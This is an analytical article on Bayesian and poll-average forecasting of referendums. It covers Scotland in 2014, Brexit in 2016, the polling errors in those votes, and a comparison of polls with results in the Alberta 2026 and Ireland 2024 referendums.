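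In a Bayesian model, the forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the polls, and updates it with the polls. Here, this produces a probability distribution for the change option's vote share. The total probability of shares above 50% is the chance that the change option wins.

### From poll counts to a forecast

Each poll supplies three counts: Yes, No and undecided, which includes the few people who said they would not vote. The model treats these as a multinomial draw, like rolling a weighted three-sided die once for each person interviewed. This accounts for sampling error. The model then converts the shares into two logarithms of odds, or logits:

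first logit = log( Yes / No )

second logit = log( (Yes + No) / undecided )

A poll with 45% Yes, 50% No and 5% undecided has a first logit of −0.105, which converts back to 47.4% Yes among people who chose a side. Forecasts of the result use this first logit. If the undecided share falls but the ratio of Yes to No stays the same, only the second logit changes.

A poll's logit has three components:

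poll = public opinion that day + company's lean + extra variation

Each polling company's lean, or house effect, stays constant throughout the campaign, and the house effects average zero across companies. Overdispersion is the extra variation between polls that neither sampling error nor house effects explain.

In the model, public opinion follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a form of mean reversion, but returns to a trend that can move instead of a fixed mean. The model uses the actual number of days between polls, so it can handle Scottish polls that came out months apart in 2012 and almost daily in September 2014.

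The trend can be flat, straight or curved, and the team chose its shape using a criterion that balances closeness of fit against complexity. For Scotland, the chosen shape was always a quadratic curve. Any slope in the trend continues until the day of the vote, so the model projects past movement forward, whereas a random walk would carry forward only the latest level.

### Eight experts as a very small poll

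The prior for Scotland came from a June 2013 survey of 12 migration experts, eight of whom gave a probability of independence. Wiśniowski and colleagues turned each probability into a distribution for the Yes share, with the same uncertainty as a poll of 125 people. For example, an expert who gave independence a 20% chance gets a distribution centred on 46.2% Yes with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The prior is the average of the eight distributions.

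Together the experts count for no more than one poll of 125 people, not the poll of 1,000 that the team describe. Averaging eight distributions gives one at least as wide as each of them, whereas combining eight samples would make the estimate more precise.

The choice of prior had a large effect on the earliest forecast. A year before the vote, the middle half of the forecast distribution ran from 44.0% to 49.8%. With an almost flat prior, it ran from 39.7% to 51.8%, about twice as wide. By the last month, the choice of prior hardly mattered.

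### Scotland in 2014

The table shows the forecasts for Scotland, where Yes received 44.7% of the vote. The last column gives the interval score, adapted to ranges that should contain the result half the time. The score is the width of the range plus four times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

| Days to vote | Chance of Yes | Median Yes share | Middle half of distribution | Score |
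|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 23% | 47.0% | 44.0% to 49.8% | 5.8 |
| 200 | 14% | 46.8% | 44.8% to 48.8% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8% | 46.5% | 44.8% to 48.1% | 3.7 |
| 30 | 2% | 44.7% | 43.2% to 46.3% | 3.1 |
| 7 | 5% | 45.7% | 44.1% to 47.4% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 7% | 46.7% | 45.2% to 48.1% | 4.9 |

The range halved over the year, but most of the narrowing came before the last 100 days. The median was exactly right a month before the vote and 2 points too high on the eve. The eve forecast scored worse than all the others from the last 200 days.

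The model did prevent an overreaction to the YouGov poll of 2–5 September, which had Yes ahead by 47% to 45% and caused alarm in Westminster. A week before the vote, the model's forecast gave Yes only a 5% chance of winning.

The forecasts published at the time were less steady, because an earlier version of the model had no house effects and reacted to the order in which companies published. On 30 July, Wiśniowski's *Scottish independence vote is too close to call* put Yes at 49%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 54%, and described the odds as almost even, though those figures imply about a one in three chance of a Yes win. The model had projected the recent narrowing of the polls forward to the vote. Three weeks later, *Odds of a Scottish yes vote are fading fast* (Wiśniowski, 2014) lowered the estimate to 47% and the chance of a Yes win to just above 5%. Good Authority later recalled that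 readers had ridiculed the July headline before the polls tightened. That tightening only weakly supports the July forecast, because the Yes vote was 4 points below its central estimate.

The table therefore shows the results of an improved model that the team ran after the vote. They used only the polls available at each date, but they already knew how the earlier version had performed.

### The companies converged on the wrong figure

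Five companies polled in early summer, again by mid-August, and in the final week. The table shows the Yes share, excluding undecided people, in each company's last poll of each period.

| Company | By mid-June | By mid-August | Final poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 40.4% | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Ipsos MORI | 40.0% | 42.6% | 47.4% |
| ICM | 45.6% | 44.7% | 47.7% |
| Survation | 47.0% | 42.5% | 47.3% |
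| Panelbase | 48.3% | 47.7% | 47.4% |
| Average | 44.3% | 44.0% | 47.5% |

The gap between the highest and lowest figures shrank from 8 points to less than 1, while the average moved from within a point of the result to almost 3 points above it. The final agreement was therefore not a sign of accuracy.

The six final polls were also closer together than random sampling would usually produce. Opinium's last poll had Yes at 47.8% too, and six simple random samples of these sizes would agree this closely only about once in 1,000 times. Weighting can legitimately reduce the spread, so this doesn't prove herding, but the polls contained less information than six independent polls would.

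The convergence is also a problem for the model. YouGov and Panelbase were 8 points apart in June and half a point apart in September, so constant leans cannot explain both gaps. If the model estimates the leans from the summer polls, it will correct the September polls for differences that had largely disappeared by then.

Some of the error in the final polls probably came from changes after the interviews. YouGov's final poll put No at 52%, and the result was 55.3%. The Centre on Constitutional Change's *Scotland's Decision* reports that YouGov reinterviewed earlier respondents on the day of the vote and put No at 54%. Late changes of mind or lower turnout among Yes supporters may therefore explain more than half of YouGov's error, although it reinterviewed only some of those respondents.

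### The EU referendum in 2016

For the EU vote, Wiśniowski and colleagues had no comparable expert survey and used a vague prior. Leave won 51.9%.

| Days to vote | Chance of Leave | Median Leave share | Middle half of distribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 6% | 36.9% | 32.0% to 42.2% | 49.0 |
| 200 | 54% | 50.7% | 45.0% to 56.4% | 11.4 |
| 100 | 19% | 46.4% | 43.8% to 49.1% | 16.5 |
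| 30 | 9% | 46.9% | 45.5% to 48.4% | 16.9 |
| 7 | 78% | 51.2% | 50.2% to 52.5% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 42% | 49.7% | 48.9% to 50.5% | 7.2 |

Later polls were much more informative than those from a year before the vote, but the improvement was uneven. The median forecast was 1.2 points too low 200 days before the vote, and the range was suitably wide. At 30 days, the median was 5 points too low and the range had shrunk by three quarters. The forecast a week before the vote was the best of the six. The last polls then narrowed the range from 2.3 to 1.6 points but increased the median's error from 0.7 to 2.2 points.

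The first two forecasts also show the danger of projecting a trend. De Carvalho and Martos (2018) studied 267 Brexit polls in *Brexit* and found that support for Leave began to fall in late 2014 and rose quickly from the second half of 2015. A forecaster who extended the curve in June 2015 would have projected a decline that was about to reverse, which probably explains the median of 36.9%. The shape of the curve could also change from one forecast date to the next, which may explain some of the jumps.

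Wiśniowski and colleagues also tested a more flexible trend made of several joined curves. It raised the eve-of-vote forecast for Leave only from 42% to 43%, but nearly doubled the chance of Scottish independence, from 7% to 13%. It also widened the range of the early forecasts. The team recommended averaging over several kinds of trend when there is no good reason to choose one.

### Why the zero-average assumption matters most at the end

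The polls alone cannot reveal an error that all the companies share, so the model treats their common figure as public opinion. As more polls arrive, its estimate of that figure becomes more precise and the forecast becomes too certain.

The table adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the size that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found in American state contests. The margins are calculated as if this error were independent of the model's own error and the forecasts were roughly normally distributed, with spreads derived from their quartiles.

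| Forecast | 95% margin in the model | 95% margin with shared error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU vote, 200 days | 16.6 points | 17.0 points | 3% |
| Scotland, eve | 4.2 points | 5.8 points | 37% |
| EU vote, eve | 2.3 points | 4.6 points | 96% |

Leaving out the shared error hardly changes the forecast range 200 days before the vote, when other uncertainty is large, but it halves the range on the eve of the EU vote. Including the error would have put the actual Leave share at about the 83rd percentile of the forecast instead of the 95th, and raised the chance of a Leave victory from 42% to about 45%. The median forecast would still have been 49.7%, because the extra term allows equally for error in either direction.

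The forecaster needs a separate term for an error shared by all the companies. Letting each company's lean vary more would not have the same effect. If ten companies have independent leans with a standard deviation of 3 points, their average has a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

Six days before the Scottish vote, Ford, Pickup and colleagues (2014) openly made the same assumption in *Polling Observatory Scottish referendum special*, part of a regular analysis of British polls. They combined polls up to 6 September and measured each company against the median pollster. Ipsos MORI reported 6.5 points more No support than the median, and Panelbase reported 4.4 points more Yes support. After adjusting for these differences, they put Yes at 48% and No at 52%. They warned that the whole industry could be biased and that, judging by past referendums, polls were somewhat more likely to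 underestimate No. They did not build this into the estimate, which was 3.3 points too low for No.

A model with a shared-error term still has to assume an expected value for that error. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, examined this assumption in the American presidential model that Gelman and others developed with *The Economist*. The model allows for errors common to all polls and sets their expected value at zero. Using the 2016 polls up to 14 days before the election, they shifted the expected error by three quarters of its standard deviation. This was only about 1 point in an even race, but it moved a substantial number of simulated electoral votes. They concluded that a headline such as an 80% chance of a Democratic victory can depend heavily on centring the error at zero,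 an assumption that cannot be checked from the polls alone.

Forecasters using the American model can check the polls against a forecast based on the economy and past elections. A referendum forecaster has a weaker check, such as the judgments of the eight Scottish experts. If the model included a term for error shared across polls, this outside evidence would keep more of its weight until the end of the campaign, because even many polls could not make the forecast certain.

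*The Economist*'s model is also an example in *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026), which presents a way to show how much different parameters contribute to a forecast's uncertainty. A similar breakdown of the referendum model would leave out shared error, because the model fixes the average lean at zero. Readers might then think that shared error adds little uncertainty, when the model doesn't account for it.

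### Did the model perform reasonably well?

Wiśniowski and colleagues judged that it did, noting that both results fell well within the distributions forecast on the eve of each vote and about 2 points from the medians. The medians were closer to the results than the final polls were. In Scotland, the median missed by 2.0 points and the average of the companies' final polls by almost 3. In the EU referendum, the median missed by 2.2 points, while the seven final polls that the British Polling Council assessed missed by 4.3 on average.

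The Scottish result was at an unremarkable 18th percentile of the model's eve-of-vote forecast distribution. "Well within" is too generous for the EU result, which was at the 95th percentile, the very edge of a 90% interval. Both results are still compatible with accurate ranges, and two referendums are far too few to measure how often the ranges contain the result. The 34 close referendums in Fisher and Renwick's list provide better evidence that the ranges were too narrow. After adjusting for the average drift, the errors of the final polls in those referendums had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, whereas the model's eve-of-vote forecasts had standard deviations of about 2.1 points for Scotland and 1.2 for the EU vote.

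The successive probabilities of a Leave victory are harder to defend. If a 9% probability is right, it should later reach 78% no more than about 12% of the time, because Leave would have to win 78% of those contests and can win only 9% overall. From 200 days before the vote onwards, the squared changes in the probability, including the final jump to 100% when Leave won, add up to 1.07. For a coherent forecast starting at 54%, this sum should average 0.25. One campaign can exceed the average by chance, but an excess this large suggests that the model's probabilities were too extreme at several dates, most obviously at 30 days.

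Its turnout forecasts also failed. They used the undecided share as a stand-in for non-voters, which implied turnout of 91.5% in Scotland and 89.8% in the EU referendum. Actual turnout was 84.6% and 72.2%, below the 95% interval both times. Evidently not everyone who gives pollsters a voting intention votes, but this doesn't invalidate the forecasts of the Yes and Leave shares.

The model was therefore a reasonable way to combine polls, and its forecast on the eve of the EU referendum rightly indicated that either side could win. Its estimates of uncertainty were much less accurate.

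### Other ways to model a poll series

The main alternative for handling house effects is to estimate them after the vote. Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* combined 66 polls from five companies before Australia's 2004 election. It models opinion as a random walk that must end at the actual result. Fixing that endpoint makes it possible to estimate each company's house effect from the distance between its polls and the path of opinion.

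The five leans averaged −2.8 points for the governing Coalition, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to −1.2. A pre-election version of the paper had assumed an average of zero, which would have put the Coalition at about 50% when it won 52.7%.

A forecaster could apply these leans to the next Australian election, but a one-off referendum has no later vote to apply them to. Even in elections, the method assumes that each company's lean stays constant, and the Scottish companies' figures show that a lean can change.

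de Carvalho and Martos wanted to track opinion after the event and did not try to forecast the vote. Their method, singular spectrum analysis, arranges overlapping stretches of the poll series in a table and splits it into components. They kept the components that formed a smooth trend and stopped adding more once the remainder looked like random noise. A multivariate version made the Leave, Remain and undecided shares add up to 100%. The trend was similar to one from local regression, which averages the polls around each date and gives the closest ones the most weight.

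Both methods use later polls to estimate opinion at earlier dates, so their smoothed estimates for April 2016 could not have been made in April. The study also did not adjust for house effects or sample sizes, although 113 of the 267 polls came from YouGov. Apparent changes in opinion may therefore partly reflect changes in which companies were polling.

Fractional models address a different weakness, the assumption that departures from a trend fade exponentially. Nielsen and Shibaev modelled support for several British parties jointly, and their model's errors were up to 15% smaller than those of fractional models that treated each party separately. Much of that advantage would presumably disappear in a two-option referendum, because one side's share determines the other's once undecided people are excluded.

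They also had five years of daily polls from one company. The Scottish and Brexit series had far fewer polls, from many companies and with long gaps early on, so a forecaster would struggle to distinguish slowly fading shocks from changes in which companies were polling. A fractional model could improve the estimate of how far opinion might move over several weeks. It would do little to reduce the largest error on the eve of the vote, since a company's polls can track changes in opinion closely and still be several points too high throughout.

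## The forecasts and final polls of June 2016, and why they missed

Fisher and Renwick's *First Forecast for the Brexit Referendum* began a series of nine public forecasts for the EU referendum in March 2016. The last forecast, published on the morning of the vote, was not the most accurate. The series is a fairer test of late polls than a model fitted afterwards, because the method hardly changed and every forecast was made before the result was known.

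### Nine forecasts from one method

Fisher and Renwick first averaged the recent polls, leaving out undecided respondents. Telephone polls had Remain much further ahead than online polls did, and nobody knew which were right, so they adjusted both kinds to the midpoint between them. They then added to Remain's share the amount the status quo had typically gained in earlier referendums. They based the width of the interval on how far those earlier results had differed from the polls.

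In March, the six latest polls, all online, had Remain at 51% on average. Moving them to the midpoint raised this to 55%. Past referendums suggested that Remain would gain about 1.5 points in the polls during the campaign and then beat the final polls by another 1.5 points, so the forecast was 58%.

Remain won 48.1%. The last two columns show how far each forecast, and the poll average behind it, was above that.

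| Forecast | Poll average | Forecast for Remain | 95% interval | Chance of Remain win | Forecast error | Poll average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 55% | 58% | 44% to 72% | 87% | 9.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 11 April | 52% | 54% | 41% to 67% | 73% | 5.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 May | 52% | 54% | 41% to 67% | 72% | 5.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 24 May | 53% | 55% | 43% to 68% | 79% | 6.9 points | 4.9 points |
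| 1 June | 52% | 54% | 42% to 66% | 73% | 5.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 8 June | 51% | 53% | 40% to 65% | 68% | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 14 June | 49% | 50% | 38% to 62% | 51% | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 19 June | 49% | 50% | 39% to 62% | 52% | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 23 June | 51% | 52% | 42% to 62% | 64% | 3.9 points | 2.9 points |

The two mid-June forecasts were the closest to the result. *A 50:50 forecast from the Historical Referendums and Polls based method* (Fisher and Renwick, 2016) appears, from the probabilities, to have been the closer of the two by a fraction of a point. *Final forecast from the Historical Referendums and Polls based method* (Fisher and Renwick, 2016) used only the last week's polls and was 2 points further from the result.

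All nine intervals contained the result. Even in March, the error of 9.9 points was well within the margin of 14. The final forecast had the best interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the result, because its range was 20 points wide, compared with 28 for the first. But the nine intervals all concern one vote, so they count as only one success. They were also wide enough to include a comfortable win for either side, as Fisher and Renwick acknowledged. With a standard deviation of about 5 points, the difference between forecasting 50% and 52% means very little.

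The forecast improved by 4 points between March and April, but only about 1 point came from a change in opinion. Fisher and Renwick (2016), in *Second forecast for the Brexit referendum*, attributed about 2 points to a smaller adjustment for telephone and online polls. They reduced the adjustment because the gap between the two kinds of poll had narrowed and because they thought their first estimate of it had been too large. The remaining point came from expecting the status quo to gain less in the time left.

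Adding a gain for the status quo made every forecast worse. The poll averages missed by 3.5 points on average, and the forecasts by 5.2. In mid-June, Fisher and Renwick saw that opinion was moving toward Leave, the opposite of what their correction assumed. They suggested that Leave campaigners might have persuaded voters that staying in the EU was the more uncertain choice, but that voters might still return to the status quo at the last moment, as some had in Scotland. They said there was no way to know which would happen.

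### The Number Cruncher Politics forecast

Matt Singh, who runs the website Number Cruncher Politics, was well known for predicting the polls' failure in the 2015 general election. In May 2016 he put the chance of a Leave victory at 19.6%, according to Business Insider's *There is less than a 20% chance of a Brexit*. The final forecast from Number Cruncher Politics (2016) raised that chance to 25% and put Remain at 53%, plus or minus 8 points.

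Singh adjusted the polls for house effects and weighted telephone and online polls equally. He then estimated each side's true support and projected how it would change by polling day. In Number Cruncher Politics' *Referendum reflection*, he reported that the poll average had overstated Remain by 3.3 points. His estimate of Remain's true support, 52%, was 3.9 points too high, and his projection of 53% was 4.9 points too high. As with Fisher and Renwick, each correction moved the forecast further from the result.

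Both forecasts started from a poll average of about 51% for Remain. Singh gave Leave a 25% chance, compared with Fisher and Renwick's 36%, because his central forecast for Remain was a point higher and his interval was narrower. He defended the 25% as a real possibility of Brexit, which is fair, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. He was less happy with his central forecast, and attributed its error to his estimate of true support.

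### Final polls that all leaned the same way

The table lists the seven final polls that the British Polling Council assessed, plus the one from TNS-BMRB with undecided people and non-voters removed.

| Company | Interviews | Method | Sample | Remain | Leave | Remain overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB | 14–19 June | Telephone | 877 | 54% | 46% | 5.9 points |
| Survation | 20 June | Telephone | 1,003 | 51% | 49% | 2.9 points |
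| ComRes | 17–22 June | Telephone | 1,032 | 54% | 46% | 5.9 points |
| Opinium | 20–22 June | Online | 3,011 | 49% | 51% | 0.9 points |
| TNS-BMRB | 16–22 June | Online | 2,320 | 49% | 51% | 0.7 points |
| Ipsos MORI | 21–22 June | Telephone | 1,592 | 52% | 48% | 3.9 points |
| Populus | 21–22 June | Online | 4,740 | 55% | 45% | 6.9 points |
| YouGov | 20–23 June | Online | 3,766 | 51% | 49% | 2.9 points |

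None of the eight polls overstated Leave. If their errors had been independent and equally likely to go in either direction, there would have been a 1 in 128 chance of all eight erring the same way. The poll with the largest sample had the largest error, and polls that finished later were not clearly more accurate than those that finished a few days earlier.

Some companies' polls moved away from the result in the last week. Ipsos had Leave at 53% a week before its final poll, only about a point too high, and at 48% in the final poll. The final poll counted only likely voters who also said the result was important to them, so the two figures are not fully comparable. YouGov had Leave 2 points ahead three days before the vote, then Remain at 51% on the eve and 52% on the day.

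Results from the polling company BMG changed the most. Its online poll of 10–15 June put Remain at 44% and was one of the few to overstate Leave. Its online poll on the day of the vote put Remain at 53%, excluding undecided people. Sampling error could explain a change of up to about 4 points, but not 9. Opinion is also unlikely to have shifted that much in a week, so BMG's sample or weighting had probably changed.

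### Telephone samples

In *The online polls were RIGHT, and other lessons from the referendum*, YouGov's editor-in-chief, Sayers (2016), blamed the telephone polls and argued that online polls had shown the true state of the race all along. According to YouGov, over the last four weeks of the campaign, telephone polls had Remain ahead by 2.7 points on average and online polls had Leave ahead by 1.8. That puts Leave at between 48% and 49% by telephone and roughly 51% online, which is about a point below the result.

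YouGov's explanation was that few people agree to a telephone interview (as few as 5%, by its account), and that those who did included too many graduates, who leaned towards Remain. YouGov sells online polls, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but it had made the same argument during the campaign. Fisher and Renwick also found that the gap between telephone and online polls shrank from 9 points in March to 2.9 in mid-June. In the early spring, it shrank because telephone polls moved towards the online ones, which hardly changed.

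The final polls only partly support the telephone explanation. The four telephone polls overstated Remain by 4.7 points on average and the four online polls by 2.9. If telephone polls had been as accurate as online ones, the average error would have fallen only from 3.8 points to 2.9.

Much of the online error came from Populus, which YouGov left out of its averages. According to YouGov, Populus weighted its sample to match the social attitudes found in an earlier survey. Attitudes to the EU are closely related to other social attitudes, so this weighting pulls a new poll towards the older survey's balance of opinion. If the older survey had too many social liberals, even a poll taken the day before the vote would have too many as well.

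Without Populus, the average error of the online polls is 1.5 points, and their average puts Leave narrowly ahead. Singh wrote that no sensible average of the final polls would have put Leave ahead. This one does, but before the vote a forecaster would have needed good reasons to drop both the telephone polls and the largest online poll.

### Turnout and the people missing from polls

Leave supporters were probably more likely to vote. Fisher and Renwick noted signs of this in April but made no adjustment, partly because some pollsters already weighted for turnout and others did not. In *Why did the UK vote to leave the European Union?*, written after the vote, Fisher thought that non-voters had more often favoured Remain and that Remain would probably have won if everyone eligible had voted. YouGov estimated that uneven turnout gave Leave an extra point or two.

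Turnout can also distort a poll because people who do not vote tend not to answer it. When a company weights its sample to match the population, voters stand in for the missing non-voters of the same age. Prosser and Mellon blame this for most of the polling error in the 2015 general election.

Suppose half the electorate is young and half is old. Half the young people vote, and 70% of those choose Remain. Of the old people, 80% vote, and 35% of those choose Remain. The result is

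Remain = (0.5 × 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 35) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 48.5%

If only voters answer the poll, and the company weights young and old people equally, it finds

Remain = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 35 = 52.5%

The poll overstates Remain by 4 points, although every respondent told the truth and then voted. These numbers are invented, and Prosser and Mellon demonstrated the effect for 2015, not 2016. But the same effect would produce an error of the right size and direction in both online and telephone polls, and interviewing closer to the vote would not reduce it.

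### The last adjustments

Many companies changed how they dealt with turnout and undecided people in their final polls. John Curtice, in The Conversation, calculated that the eight final polls put Remain at 52% on average, and would have put it at 50% if the companies had kept their earlier methods and Populus had not adjusted its figures as it did. About half of the error therefore came from decisions made in the last few days. The adjustments as a whole raised Remain's share, although real differences in turnout probably helped Leave.

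The treatment of undecided people seems to account for a small part of this. Number Cruncher Politics listed the final polls with their undecided shares. Removing the undecided from those eight polls gives an average of 51.4% for Remain, compared with 51.9% in the table above. Most of the difference comes from ORB, which had Remain at 49% and Leave at 47% in that list, or 51% to 49% without the undecided, whereas the British Polling Council has ORB at 54% to 46%.

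Undecided people did not swing heavily to Leave either. In the British Election Study's panel, those still undecided in the last fortnight split 53 to 47 for Remain. Undecided voters are expected to move to the status quo, but Prosser and Mellon point out that this expectation failed to predict the direction of the polling error in 2016. The panel result is compatible with their point, because such a small Remain lead among so few voters could not offset an error of 3 or 4 points elsewhere.

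### Whether Leave led all along

Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley estimated how far each polling company overstated Remain. The estimates range from 2.2 points for TNS-BMRB to 6.7 for ComRes, with ICM at 2.7, YouGov at 3.2, Populus at 6.0 and Ipsos MORI at 6.3. After correcting for these differences, they found Leave ahead on every day from 11 January until the referendum. Its lead was smallest on 4 February, at 0.4 points, and largest on 12 June, at 13.2.

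Clarke and colleagues could make these estimates only after the vote because they used Jackman's model, which fixes the end of the series at the actual result. The model also holds each company's lean constant, so a company that overstated Remain in June is treated as having overstated it by the same amount in January.

A simpler calculation gives a similar picture for June. Fisher and Renwick's final poll average overstated Remain by 2.9 points. Subtracting 2.9 from all their averages puts Remain at 52% in March, 49% in April and early May, 50% in late May, 49% on 1 June, 48% on 8 June and 46% in mid-June. Leave was therefore probably ahead throughout June, but late May looks like a tie. The March figure relies on the large adjustment for online polls that Fisher and Renwick later reduced.

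Both calculations assume a constant error, but the gap between telephone and online polls shrank, which is evidence against that assumption. Clarke and colleagues also ran a version with one lean for each method, in which online polls overstated Remain by 5.1 points and telephone polls by 9.2. But YouGov, ICM and TNS-BMRB, which conducted more than two thirds of the online polls, each had an individual lean below 3.3 points. The estimate of Leave support before the final day evidently depends a good deal on which version is used.

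The peak on 12 June is the least believable figure. A lead of 13.2 points would mean that Leave had 56.6% and lost almost 5 points in the next 11 days. In the British Election Study's panel, only about 6% of people had switched sides in either direction since April, and more of them had moved to Leave than to Remain. Even if the panel understates switching, such a large late move to Remain is unlikely.

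Clarke and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that observers who had modelled the polls might not have been surprised by the result, because correcting for the polls' leans depends on knowing the result. Without it, Wiśniowski and colleagues had to assume that the leans averaged zero, and their model gave Leave a 9% chance a month before the vote and 42% on the eve.

### Late movement after the murder of Jo Cox

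On 16 June a man murdered the Labour MP Jo Cox, who had campaigned for Remain, and both sides suspended their campaigns. Over the following days the polls seemed to turn towards Remain, and Fortune's *The ‘In’ Campaign Pulled Ahead in Two New ‘Brexit’ Opinion Polls* (2016) reported that three of six new polls had shifted that way. Clarke and colleagues thought the murder might have started a decline in Leave support that lasted until the vote.

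The dates fit this explanation poorly. Their estimate of Leave support peaked four days before the murder, and Singh saw Remain gaining over the last ten days, a period that also began before the murder. A model of noisy polls cannot date a turning point to within a few days. The murder may therefore still have mattered, but the polls are weak evidence that it did.

Singh argued that Remain really did gain late, and gained even more on the day of the vote, because polls can get a side's share wrong and still show correctly whether it is rising or falling. This holds when the error is constant, but Curtice's calculation suggests that the error changed. New methods added about 2 points to Remain in the final polls, and Fisher and Renwick's average also rose by 2 points between 19 and 23 June, so the whole apparent gain could have come from the new methods.

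Fisher and Renwick had doubts about the gain at the time because they had shortened the period covered by their average from two weeks to one, rounding exaggerated the change, and more of the polls included Northern Ireland. Including Northern Ireland can explain very little of the gain, since it casts fewer than 3% of the UK's votes and its 56% for Remain raises the national figure by only about 0.2 points.

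The best evidence for a late gain by Remain comes from YouGov, which went back to earlier respondents on the day of the vote and found Remain a point higher. Its statistical model also showed a move to Remain in the final week. Ipsos MORI found Remain 2 points higher on the day, but from only 546 interviews, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Remain may therefore have gained a point or so, but there is no good evidence of a late swing to Leave that would explain the final polls' error. In the Ipsos MORI poll, 13% of voters said they might change their minds, so a swing was possible, but this doesn't show that one happened.

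### Inquiries after the vote

The pollsters never examined the failure as thoroughly as the one in 2015. The British Polling Council decided against another independent inquiry because the referendum was a unique event and its lessons might not apply to general elections. Instead, it asked its members to review their own methods, and in December 2016 it held a seminar with two other research bodies on topics including interview methods, undecided voters, turnout and the changes made during the campaign.

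In 2018 a House of Lords committee called for tighter oversight of polling (UK Parliament, *Time for better oversight of polling and online political communications*, 2018). It found that polls had not become less accurate but that confidence in them had suffered (Research Live, *Lords report calls for BPC to have greater polling oversight*). Neither body established how much of the 2016 error came from each cause. Later writers have sometimes been more certain than the evidence allows. For example, *Why Do Polls Fail?* (Philippou, 2021) names non-response as the main cause but does not test it against the alternatives.

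### Which account fits best, and what it means for late polls

The evidence favours Singh's view that the polls had the level of support wrong, but roughly half of the error probably came from the final adjustments, and Remain's late gain was smaller than he thought. The rest of the error most likely came from unrepresentative samples, since online polls also overstated support for Remain and undecided voters did not favour Leave. If Remain did gain a point after the last interviews, the polls were a point further off than the result suggests.

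On this account, the mid-June forecasts were closest partly by luck. Leave may have had about 54% at the time, while the polls understated it by about 3 points and showed 51%, close to the 51.9% it won nine days later. A forecaster could not have known that the polling error and the later fall in Leave's support would nearly cancel out, so the accuracy of those forecasts is no reason to prefer polls from nine days before a vote.

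If Curtice's calculation explains the whole late rise, the final polls deserve less trust than polls taken so close to a vote normally would. The interviews were recent, but the published figures relied on new, untested guesses about turnout and undecided people. A forecaster would have done better to recalculate each final poll with the company's earlier method, where the published tables allowed it, and to treat the difference between the two results as a sign of how uncertain the headline figure was.

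In Clarke and colleagues' account, the date of a poll mattered less than the company that conducted it. If each company's lean towards one side was constant, a poll from May, corrected for that lean, was nearly as good a guide to the winner as one from the eve of the vote. But forecasters could learn the size of the correction only from the result on 24 June, and without it they could not tell which side was ahead, even from the last week's polls.

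## Polls and results in referendums since Brexit

On 19 October 2026, voters in the Canadian province of Alberta answered ten referendum questions. One was whether Alberta should remain in Canada or begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. The other nine were about immigration, voting rules and provincial powers. Polls on the separation question were close to the result for months before the vote, while polls on most of the other questions were still far from the results in October.

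The table compares the Alberta polls with those for Ireland's family amendment of March 2024. It shows support for the change option, excluding undecided people, and the error in percentage points, calculated before rounding. These ballots are included because they all had polls at two or more stages of the campaign, though Ireland's result would also rank among the biggest surprises. The sample is not representative, since it omits well-known votes such as Colombia's in 2016, Chile's in 2022 and Australia's in 2023.

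| Ballot | Seven weeks or more before | About a month before | Final polls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta: begin separation process | 27.1% (+2.1) | 24.6% (−0.5) | 26.9% (+1.8) | 25.1% |
| Alberta: proof of citizenship to vote | 73.3% (+15.3) | | 68.4% (+10.4) | 58.1% |
| Alberta: more control over immigration | 71.4% (+16.6) | 65.3% (+10.4) | 63.8% (+9.0) | 54.8% |
| Alberta: 12-month wait for social support | 69.8% (+16.6) | | 66.3% (+13.2) | 53.1% |
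| Alberta: public services limited by immigration status | 64.4% (+12.0) | 66.3% (+13.8) | 65.3% (+12.8) | 52.5% |
| Alberta: health and school fees for temporary residents | 68.2% (+16.4) | | 62.4% (+10.6) | 51.8% |
| Alberta: abolish the federal Senate | 54.2% (+6.9) | | 53.2% (+6.0) | 47.3% |
| Alberta: provinces choose senior judges | 59.2% (+13.9) | | 51.2% (+5.8) | 45.4% |
| Alberta: provincial law overrides federal law | 58.2% (+14.1) | | 50.6% (+6.4) | 44.2% |
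| Alberta: opt out of federal programmes, keep the money | 50.6% (+8.2) | 50.0% (+7.6) | 46.1% (+3.6) | 42.4% |
| Ireland: family amendment | | 78% (+46) | 61%, then 49% (+29, then +17) | 32% |

The separation figures are averages of eight polls from May to August, three polls from September, and the last poll from each of seven companies. Each figure for the other Alberta questions comes from one poll, by Research Co. in August, Angus Reid in September or Pollara in October. The earlier Irish figures come from The Irish Times and the later ones from RED C.

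### Alberta's separation question

In the official count of Alberta's referendum, 1,556,316 voters (74.9%) chose to stay in Canada and 520,233 chose the separation process (Lavallee-Koenig, *Alberta referendum official results*, 2026). Turnout was 70.4% (Elections Alberta, *Referendum Official Results*, 2026).

The Writ, a Canadian newsletter on polls and elections, published a weighted average of polls throughout the campaign. On the day of the vote, the average was 73.5% for staying in Canada, excluding undecided people, which was 1.4 points below the result (Grenier, 2026, *Polls point to landslide win for Remain side in Alberta referendum*). At the end of August, it was about 70% to 26%, or 73% excluding undecided people (Grenier, 2026, *Alberta Referendum Poll Tracker*). Seven more weeks of polling improved the average by about half a point. That change means very little because the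 tracker combined polls with different wordings, and one company, Leger, had offered joining the United States as an extra answer.

Individual companies' figures were also fairly steady. The table shows support for staying in Canada, excluding undecided people.

| Company | May to early July | August | September to 4 October | Final poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angus Reid | 63.2% | 64.9% | | 66.0% |
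| Leger | 73.9% | 73.9% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Ipsos | 79.1% | | 77.8% | 75.3% |
| Pollara | 75.3% | | | 76.0% |
| Research Co. | | 77.1% | | 77.1% |
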